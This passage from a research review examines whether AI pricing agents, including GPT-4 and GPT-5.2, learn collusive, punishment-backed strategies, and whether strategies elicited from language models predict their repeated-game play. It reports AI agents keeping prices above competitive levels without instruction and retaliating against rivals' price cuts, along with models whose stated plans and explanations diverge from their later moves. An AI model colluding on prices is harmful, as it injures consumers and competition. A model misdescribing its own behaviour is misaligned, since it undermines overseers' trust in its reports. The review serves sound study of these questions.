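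The other firm responded by cutting its own price. When both firms had been charging 1.78, it cut to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The deviation was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average.

In prisoner's dilemma terms, this looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness. Grim trigger never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that programs that keep experimenting will eventually defect, so a pair that never forgave would soon lose its high profits. After a small forced price cut, both firms lowered their prices further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues consider this hard to explain without punishment, for instance as prices simply drifting back to a resting point.

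Later work has found the pattern in other trained pricing agents. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports it in every retained run, although the harshness varied. In about a fifth of the simulations where the deviation paid, the agents retaliated too weakly to deter it. A price cut after a deviation therefore does not establish deterrence. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) counts any cut within five periods as evidence of cooperation, a standard that an ordinary competitor could meet by following a rival's price down.

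### Is it really punishment?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews objections from several economists that high prices can result from how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted programs set competitive prices if they also update the values of prices they didn't choose, which suggests that the ordinary method keeps prices high by leaving better options unevaluated. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that two programs learning together can make correlated errors that keep prices high without any punishment. Epivent and Lambin found that a forced price *rise* also sets off a price war.

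Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random, as theirs did, learn genuinely collusive strategies. The 2020 results give this some support. When the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, their profits were only a little above the competitive level, as expected if high prices depend on the threat of later punishment.

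Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same pricing game, then froze the pairs' tables and tested the objections on them. They reproduced the original pattern, including the finding that a one-period price cut usually loses money (it did in 92% of pairs). In 960 pairs, forcing one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level also led the other to cut its price. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the pair would recover from any disturbance.

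The last two findings are weaker evidence against punishment than they may seem. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the expected price, upward or downward. A strategy that returns from every state can also involve real punishment. For example, two copies of win-stay, lose-shift always return to mutual cooperation, but only after a round of mutual defection, which gives both players a lower payoff than cooperation.

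A stronger objection is that other deviations are profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one firm's table fixed and calculated the other firm's most profitable strategy against it, which raised that firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. A one-period test can miss such a strategy because it returns the deviating agent to its old one straight away. For example, suppose two Forgivers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another. If a researcher forces one to defect once, the pair starts alternating, and the deviator averages 5/(1 + 0.9) = 2.63 points a round instead of 3. Defection therefore looks unprofitable in the test, although defecting in every round against a Forgiver would average 3.11.

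The two teams still disagree about how close the programs come to equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their sessions, neither firm could do better given the other's strategy, at least in the states the pair reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find this in only one of 1,024 pairs. They believe the earlier calculation considered only one-step improvements. They also trained their programs differently, using a fixed number of steps and regular restarts. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation was smaller but still 10.4%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the restarts don't explain all of the difference between the two teams' results.

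Agents may not discover such opportunities during training because they have little relevant experience of them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that table entries for unusual prices keep their starting values or reflect only a few samples. Calvano and colleagues had their agents explore more thoroughly, with about 20 random updates per entry, enough to remove most of the influence of the starting values. But exploration faded steadily, so many of those updates came while the other firm was also still setting many of its prices at random, which makes them less informative about its later behavior.

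The learned strategies also depend heavily on the partner. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the frozen pairs averaged 0.67, but agents from different pairs averaged only 0.13 when matched with each other. In a separate test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the trained agents with a grim-trigger opponent that began by charging a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. An agent that appears to punish and forgive its training partner may therefore still play badly against another reciprocal player.

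### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs with OpenAI's GPT-4. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In each period, each agent saw up to 100 periods of market history and the plans it had written for itself in the previous period. The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, one that repeated the importance of profit and one that included the statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, and higher with the first.

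The researchers estimated how each agent's price varied with both firms' previous prices, without forcing a price cut. Under the profit-focused instructions, an agent set its price 0.10 lower for each 1.00 that its rival's last price was lower, compared with 0.02 under the other instructions. Agents also tended to stay close to their own last price, so under the profit-focused instructions the response to a lasting cut of 1.00 by the rival would build up to about 0.10/(1 − 0.48) = 0.20.

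Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that, in the same pricing game, a firm interested only in current profit would cut its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit a rival cuts. They also found a positive relationship of the same kind, with a coefficient of 0.21, when they told a language model to consider only the current period.

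In the agents' written plans, only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues returned games to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. Replacing the plan also erased the agent's other notes, which may have contributed to the changes, but this can't easily explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

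These results show that a written plan can influence the next price, but not what the agent would do if its rival cut prices. The researchers chose not to ask the agents directly for their strategies, citing a 2024 study by Manning, Zhu and Horton that found models unreliable at predicting their own behaviour.

### Forced price cuts with language models

Tran and Yu ran the forced-deviation test on language models. They copied a market mid-game, forced one firm to cut its price in one copy, and compared its rival's next prices in the two copies. Both copies used the same random seeds, so any difference came from the cut, apart from some variation in how the models ran. Researchers could use the same procedure to check a model's elicited answer about CD against what it does when a partner defects mid-game.

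Of the nine prompted models in the pricing tests, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. When the rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own by 1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have lowered its price by 0.37. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses, but did not retaliate when the test gave them a reason to.

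The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, against different scripted rivals. One rival copied the model's last price, like a tit-for-tat player. Another repeatedly undercut the monopoly price unless a costly price war deterred it for a while. The table shows the results of pairing each trained model with a copy of itself, using the first training run of each kind. The last column is in units of one period's competitive profit.

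| Trained against | Profit relative to competitive pricing | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from making the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 times | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheating rival | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The two pairs looked the same in their usual prices, just as unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players look the same while everyone cooperates. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned not to undercut, but its rival had never cut prices first, and it did not learn to respond to such a cut. The model trained against a cheater had learned to copy its rival's last price, which made undercutting unprofitable when it played against its own copy. Only four of nine training runs produced this second result, a pair that kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable, and even in those pairs cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

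None of the language models learned on its own to wage the price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, although it would have been profitable. In roughly 40,000 responses to being undercut, the models tried it between 5 and 23 times in each of the nine runs. Q-learning programs, which explored every price and had 30 times as much experience, learned it in 49 of 50 runs. When Tran and Yu inserted the price war into one in ten of the language model's responses during training, the model learned to use it. But in three of four runs, the model later used it only in situations similar to those where they had inserted it. When a rival undercut the price that the model's copies normally charged, the model matched the cut instead.

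## Whether elicited strategies match actual play

When every call starts afresh, a language model's move depends only on the prompt and on chance. If a researcher asks for a move after CD and a game later produces the same prompt, both moves are drawn from the same probabilities and should agree apart from random variation. An elicited strategy can therefore differ systematically from actual play only if the prompts differ or the provider changes the model in between. The prompt during play may, for instance, contain a longer record, a different statement of how long the game lasts, or a message from the other player.

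Some agents play from a prompt as short as the question used to elicit their strategy. Pal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Phelps and Russell in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played repeated games while seeing only the previous round. Such an agent can only have a memory-one strategy, and five questions in the wording of the game would capture it completely. Most agents see more than the previous round, so researchers have to test whether their elicited strategies match how they play.

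### Thirty ten-round games

The most direct comparison so far comes from Pal and colleagues, who also let their five models play each other. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself once, for a total of 15 games of ten rounds each. They ran the set twice, telling the models once that the interaction would last "at least 10 rounds" and once that it would last exactly 10.

With "at least 10 rounds", all five models cooperated in every round of every game. With exactly 10, four of them did so again. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, in every game it played. The 30 games together produced these moves:

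| Situation | Moves | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 60 | 60 |
| After CC | 540 | 534 |
| After CD | 0 | – |
| After DC | 0 | – |
| After DD | 0 | – |

The games therefore test only p0 and pCC, two of the five numbers in each elicited strategy. The strategies differ mainly in the other three, which never applied in any game. GPT-5 defected only in the last round, when nobody could respond.

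The elicited values of pCC match actual play well. Each model made 108 moves after CC, and every model except GPT-5 cooperated in all of them, as it had in all 50 elicitation calls. GPT-5 defected six times, always in the last round of a game of exactly ten rounds, and a memory-one strategy cannot include a rule about the last round. In those games, GPT-5 cooperated in 48 of its 54 moves after CC, or 89%. A researcher who recorded pCC = 0.89 would predict that two copies keep up mutual cooperation for about five rounds on average, but they kept it up for nine rounds and then both defected.

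Gemini is the only model whose opening move could have shown a mismatch. It cooperated in 41 of 50 calls about the first round, so its elicited p0 is 0.82. In the games, it cooperated in all 12 of its opening moves. If each move had an independent 0.82 chance of being cooperative, the probability of this would be 0.82¹² ≈ 0.09, so the result is weak evidence against the elicited number. That number is also uncertain. When Pal and colleagues sent the same first-round prompt again for their memory-two experiment, Gemini cooperated in 45 of 50 calls. At that rate, the probability of 12 cooperative openings would be 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

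At 0.82, one would expect about two opening defections among the 12. Each would have forced the other player to respond to a defection, so the games would have provided at least some evidence about retaliation.

### What the prompt says about the length of the game

Even a clear mismatch in these games would have been hard to explain, because the play prompts differed from the elicitation prompts in several ways. The elicitation prompts mentioned "several rounds", included only the previous round's results and used the phrase "a new round" for the next one. The play prompts specified a number of rounds and listed every round so far by number.

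The statement about the game's length could explain Gemini's opening moves. When the elicitation prompt gave a stopping probability of 0.01, Gemini opened with cooperation in 49 of 50 calls. If a promise of ten rounds had the same effect, there would be a 78% chance of all 12 openings being cooperative.

Smaller changes matter too. The memory-two experiment included questions about the second round of a game. These gave the model one past round, just like the memory-one questions, but called it "the first round" instead of "the previous round" and said that the second round came next. Claude and GPT-4o gave the same answers to both versions, and GPT-5's answers changed little. The largest changes, in cooperative answers out of 50, were:

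| Model | Outcome reported | "The previous round" | "The first round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | DD | 21 | 4 |
| Llama | CD | 13 | 3 |
| Llama | DD | 28 | 50 |

A player may have good reason to treat a defection at the start of a game differently from one in the middle. But a memory-one strategy has only one probability of cooperating for both cases, so the probability that Gemini and Llama give depends on whether the wording of the question suggests the start or the middle. The play prompts number the rounds, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to what these models would do in round two of a real game.

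Pal and colleagues also asked each model for a move in a game played only once, telling it that it wouldn't interact with the other agent again. In 50 calls each, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated 8 times and Llama cooperated every time. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had always cooperated in the opening round of a repeated game, so the prospect of later rounds explains their opening cooperation better than a general inclination to cooperate does. Llama's opening cooperation didn't depend on that prospect.

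These answers make the cooperation in round ten puzzling, because the last of ten announced rounds offers the same incentives as a game played once. Claude and GPT-4o always cooperated in round ten but never in the single-round game. They may have failed to work out from "lasts 10 rounds" and "Round 10" that nothing would follow, especially as they had to answer without written reasoning. Or the nine rounds of mutual cooperation in the prompt may have outweighed the incentive to defect. Either explanation is a problem for predicting play from questions that leave out most of the record.

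### How much of the record the model sees

*The Memory Curse* tests the effect of the record on a much larger scale. Copies of seven open-weight models played four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, with a stated 99% chance of another round after each one. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80, and ran every setting three times. Cooperation fell as the record got longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

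The prisoner's dilemma was the game least affected. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in it.

| Model | 1 round visible | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the seven models | 100 | 100 | 99.9–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |

The games in the top row contained almost no defections. They therefore show that a long record of mutual cooperation doesn't disturb cooperation, but not whether a longer record would change how the five models respond to a defection.

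GPT-OSS-20B's strategy may have changed less than the collapse in its cooperation rate suggests. When two copies play each other, both see each defection in the record before their next move, so a small change in strategy can have a large effect on cooperation. Suppose two copies are either cooperating or feuding, and that each round a feud has a 1% chance of starting if they are cooperating and a 10% chance of ending if they are feuding. In the long run, they cooperate about 91% of the time. If a longer record lowers the chance of ending a feud from 10% to 1%, they cooperate only 50% of the time.

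Two further experiments in *The Memory Curse* test the strategy more directly. Both used the Trust Game, another game in which a cooperative player risks being exploited. In one, a player who saw two past rounds played against a copy of itself that saw 80. The player with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. In the other, players saw 80 rounds, but the researchers replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the length of the prompt cannot have been the main cause of the decline. However, the invented rounds also gave players strong evidence that their partner was friendly, which is a sensible reason to cooperate more.

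Cooperation also generally held up better with long records when the players had to give their move without reasoning first. Pal and colleagues found the biggest contrast in Llama 3.3 70B. With 80 visible rounds, in the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, it cooperated in 100% of moves without reasoning and 6.9% with it. That game exaggerates the typical effect, but it shows that a strategy elicited as single-letter answers could be a poor description of how the same model plays in a program that lets it reason before each move.

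Further training also affects how a model uses the record of past rounds. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open-weight models: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, a version further trained on examples of good answers, and a version then trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several games with either 2 or 40 past rounds visible. Across the six games with two options, the longer record lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the models trained on examples and 10.9 in the fully trained ones. Cooperation fell in all seven fully trained models. None of the models has more than about 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is unknown.

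Cooperation was also far below the near-perfect rates in the table above. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with 40 rounds visible, the fully trained models cooperated in only about 10% of moves.

To remove the feedback between players, Liu and colleagues also asked for single decisions in a public goods game, with records from earlier games either shown or hidden. When the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in the models trained on examples and 22 in the fully trained ones. When the prompt announced the last round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points, though these varied widely between models. Contributing in the last round reduces a player's points whatever happened before, so a player who cared only about points would ignore the record, but the trained models did not. This fits the second explanation of why Claude and GPT-4o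 cooperated in round ten, where a friendly record would have raised cooperation instead of lowering it.

An experiment that altered the record in mid-game found much smaller effects. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models from OpenAI and Google play 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. From round 14 on, they gave the models either the full record, a record without the opponent's defections, only the last three rounds, or only the last seven. Cooperation then fell by 5.4 points with the full record, 5.1 without the defections, 4.4 with three rounds and 7.0 with seven.

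The researchers conclude that by round 14 the models had settled into defecting and continued even after the evidence for it was gone. But cooperation fell about as much when the record was unaltered, so the alterations had no clear effect. The experiment may have been too small to detect one. Each figure comes from 48 games, and even if every move were independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these declines would be about four points. In half of the runs, the models also had their memory switched off, which presumably left no record to alter.

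The counts of moves are more informative. In the first 14 rounds against an opponent that always defected, the model tested by Monoli and colleagues defected 92% of the time after its own defections. They report this figure as the rate of retaliation after the opponent's defections, but the counts behind it cover only the rounds that followed a defection by the model. In the notation used here, pDD was about 0.08 and pCD about 0.60. By contrast, all five strategies that Pal and colleagues elicited cooperate at least as much after DD as after CD.

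The contrast comes partly from pooling. Agents that nearly always cooperate supply most of the rounds that follow CD, and agents that nearly always defect supply most of those that follow DD, so the pooled figures would show this pattern even if no single agent did. A comparison between elicited answers and play therefore has to treat each model and prompt separately.

### Beliefs, explanations and messages

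A model may also fail to act on what it has worked out from the record. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B. In one test, the model repeatedly played a two-option game against an opponent that chose each option with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate that probability from the model's internal numbers just before it moved. Separately, they asked the model to state the probability in words.

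Across three kinds of game, the probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. Acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Writing these estimates into the prompt influenced the models' moves more than the internal information did, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

The paper's example prompt shows a basic failure. Option B gives the model at least 7.9 points and option A at most 4.4, whatever the opponent does. According to the prompt's record of play, the model still chose A in rounds two and eight, which no belief about the opponent could justify if the goal was to score points.

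The 95% figure is the share of games with an improvement and doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so a model that only occasionally picked the worse option could still be improved in nearly every game. The researchers also trained the probe on the correct answers, and the information it learned to find may not be in a form the model can use.

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) found much better agreement between beliefs and moves in games played once than Sobotka and colleagues found in repeated games. One of these was the 11–20 game, in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more, so a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19. When the researchers told the models how deeply their opponent reasoned, most models worked out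 the best reply, and those built to reason before answering did clearly better than the others. Sobotka and colleagues asked their models for only a single letter, which may explain part of the difference. The games played once also had no earlier rounds for the models to interpret.

Both studies are more relevant to written strategies than to history-by-history elicitation. A model that describes its opponent's behaviour less accurately than it represents it internally may also describe its own future behaviour poorly. History-by-history elicitation doesn't require such a description, because the letter the model gives in answer to each history is itself a move.

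Explanations that a model gives during play can also fail to match its later moves. *From Thought to Action* (Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) presents Reason2Act, a tool that displays each move of a game beside the model's explanation for it. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash argues in round one that it is rational to defect in every round of a finite game. It then cooperates in rounds two and three, explaining in round three that the opponent may be playing tit-for-tat. In another, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B adopts cooperation in round three as a long-term strategy against tit-for-tat, then defects in round ten, explaining that defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 5.

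In these examples, each explanation fits the move it accompanies. But the explanations change from round to round, so the plan a model states in round one is a poor guide to what it does in round three. Tsai and colleagues present the examples as a demonstration and report no rate of mismatches, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

Messages between players can change play even when they aren't binding. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open-weight models in ten-round matches. In half of the matches, each player sent the other one sentence before every move. Averaged over four games and six cover stories, players changed their move from the previous round 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate fell by 45.8 percentage points. Messages made play significantly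 steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, and less steady in five.

Much of the switching came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which mostly alternated between the two options every round. In the two games the researchers describe in detail, most alternating pairs switched in step. In prisoner's dilemma notation, two such players would defect after CC and cooperate after DD, the reverse of tit-for-tat. An elicitation prompt that included a message might easily have missed this behaviour.

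The measure shows whether players repeated their own last move. It doesn't show whether they did what their messages announced. The researchers' follow-up is more useful for checking an elicited strategy. They took recorded games, changed only the current message in each prompt, and read the model's probabilities for the two moves. If p is the probability of cooperating in one round and q in the next, two independent moves differ with probability

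p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how much the model's policy changed between the rounds, and the other two measure how random its moves were. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the moves differ with probability 0.5, of which 0.16 comes from the change in policy and 0.34 from randomness. In Qwen, messages reduced both parts.

If an agent states its strategy before playing and the statement stays in the prompt, the statement may steady the agent's moves, much as a message does. The strategy will then look more accurate than it would have been if nobody had asked for it.

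### A test for one model

A fairly small experiment could settle the question for one model and one prompt. The elicitation and play prompts would have the same wording, including the statement about length, the numbering of rounds and the permission to reason, and would differ only in the number of past rounds listed. The names of the two options would swap places in half of the games.

The model would play two versions of the game. In the first, it would see only the last round, exactly as in the elicitation prompt. Its play must then match its elicited strategy, so any gap points to a fault in the procedure or a change in the model. In the second, it would see the full history of play. A gap that appears only in the second version measures the effect of the earlier rounds, which the elicitation prompt leaves out.

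The opponent can again be a tit-for-tat player that also defects at planned moments. Suppose it defects in rounds 5 and 6 and cooperates in round 7, whatever the model does. For Claude, the answers that Pal and colleagues elicited with one past round and with two past rounds then predict different moves:

| Strategy | Round 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Points in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
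| Claude, one-round answers | C | D | C | C | C | C | 25 |
| Claude, two-round answers | C | D | D | D | C | D | 24 |
| GPT-4o, either set | C | D | D | D | D | D | 21 |

Claude's move in round 7 would show which set of answers better describes its actual play, if either does. The researcher should compare moves as well as payoffs, because the last column shows that Claude's two strategies earn almost the same total even though they disagree in three of the last four rounds. A payoff close to the predicted one could therefore come from a quite different pattern of retaliation.

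The defections should fall in different rounds in different games, so that the response to a defection can be told apart from the response to a particular round number. A model that never defects unprovoked will produce few DC rounds. In that case, the researcher can override one of its moves, as economists did with trained pricing agents, and record what it does next.

As with written programs, the researcher compares answers and moves separately for each history. When both rates are near one half, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 20 points with 50 answers and 50 independent moves, and about 7 points with 400 of each. Moves from the same game are not independent because they share a record, so the researcher should calculate the margin by resampling whole games, as Lorè and colleagues do. Deciding in advance how large a gap still counts as a match also helps, because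 a small experiment may find no significant difference even when one exists.

If the rates differ, the researcher can find the cause by sending the model the recorded histories again, with the older rounds removed or the game's length restated, and seeing which change makes the model's moves match its elicited answers. Fifty games of 20 rounds against a scripted opponent take only 1,000 calls.

None of the studies cited here appears to have fully tested whether elicited strategies match actual play. Pal and colleagues elicited strategies from the models that played their games, but no player defected early enough for the others to respond. Liu and colleagues gave models records of real games, but their main results compare the models' answers when the record was shown with their answers when it was hidden, rather than with the moves originally made.

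### Reasons to use elicited strategies anyway

Most of the mismatches found so far between elicited strategies and actual play involve changes in the prompt. An elicited strategy still accurately describes the model under the prompt that produced it, which is what a user needs to know if the agent will run on that prompt. For any other agent, the strategy is a prediction that users can test by having the agent play the game.

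Predictions from elicited strategies have matched actual play reasonably well where they have been tested. The strategies implied full cooperation in every game without Gemini, and the agents in those games did cooperate fully, except for GPT-5's defections in the last round. This is weak evidence that elicited strategies predict play, because the much cruder prediction that everyone always cooperates would have been even more accurate.

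A model's elicited strategy also sometimes resembles how another model from the same family played. OpenAI's GPT-4 played like a grim trigger in the games described earlier, and GPT-4o's elicited strategy is grim trigger. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, an older Claude model was the readiest to restore cooperation, and Claude Sonnet 4's elicited strategy is Forgiver. However, these comparisons are between different versions, and Llama doesn't fit the pattern. Llama 3 cooperated little against random opponents, whereas Pal and colleagues found no sign that Llama 3.3 70B was less cooperative than the other models they tested.

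Some answers hardly change when the prompt does, which is a better reason for confidence. Pal and colleagues asked models what they would do after a round of CD, using 21 prompts that had no added instruction and varied the payoffs, the stopping probability and the number of past rounds. Claude and GPT-4o never cooperated in 1,050 calls each, and Gemini cooperated in four of its 1,050. It is therefore fairly safe to predict that these three models will retaliate immediately when given neutral prompts of this kind, although long histories of play remain untested.

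Their forgiveness is much harder to predict, since GPT-4o's answers after DD changed sharply with the payoffs, and Claude's with the round before.
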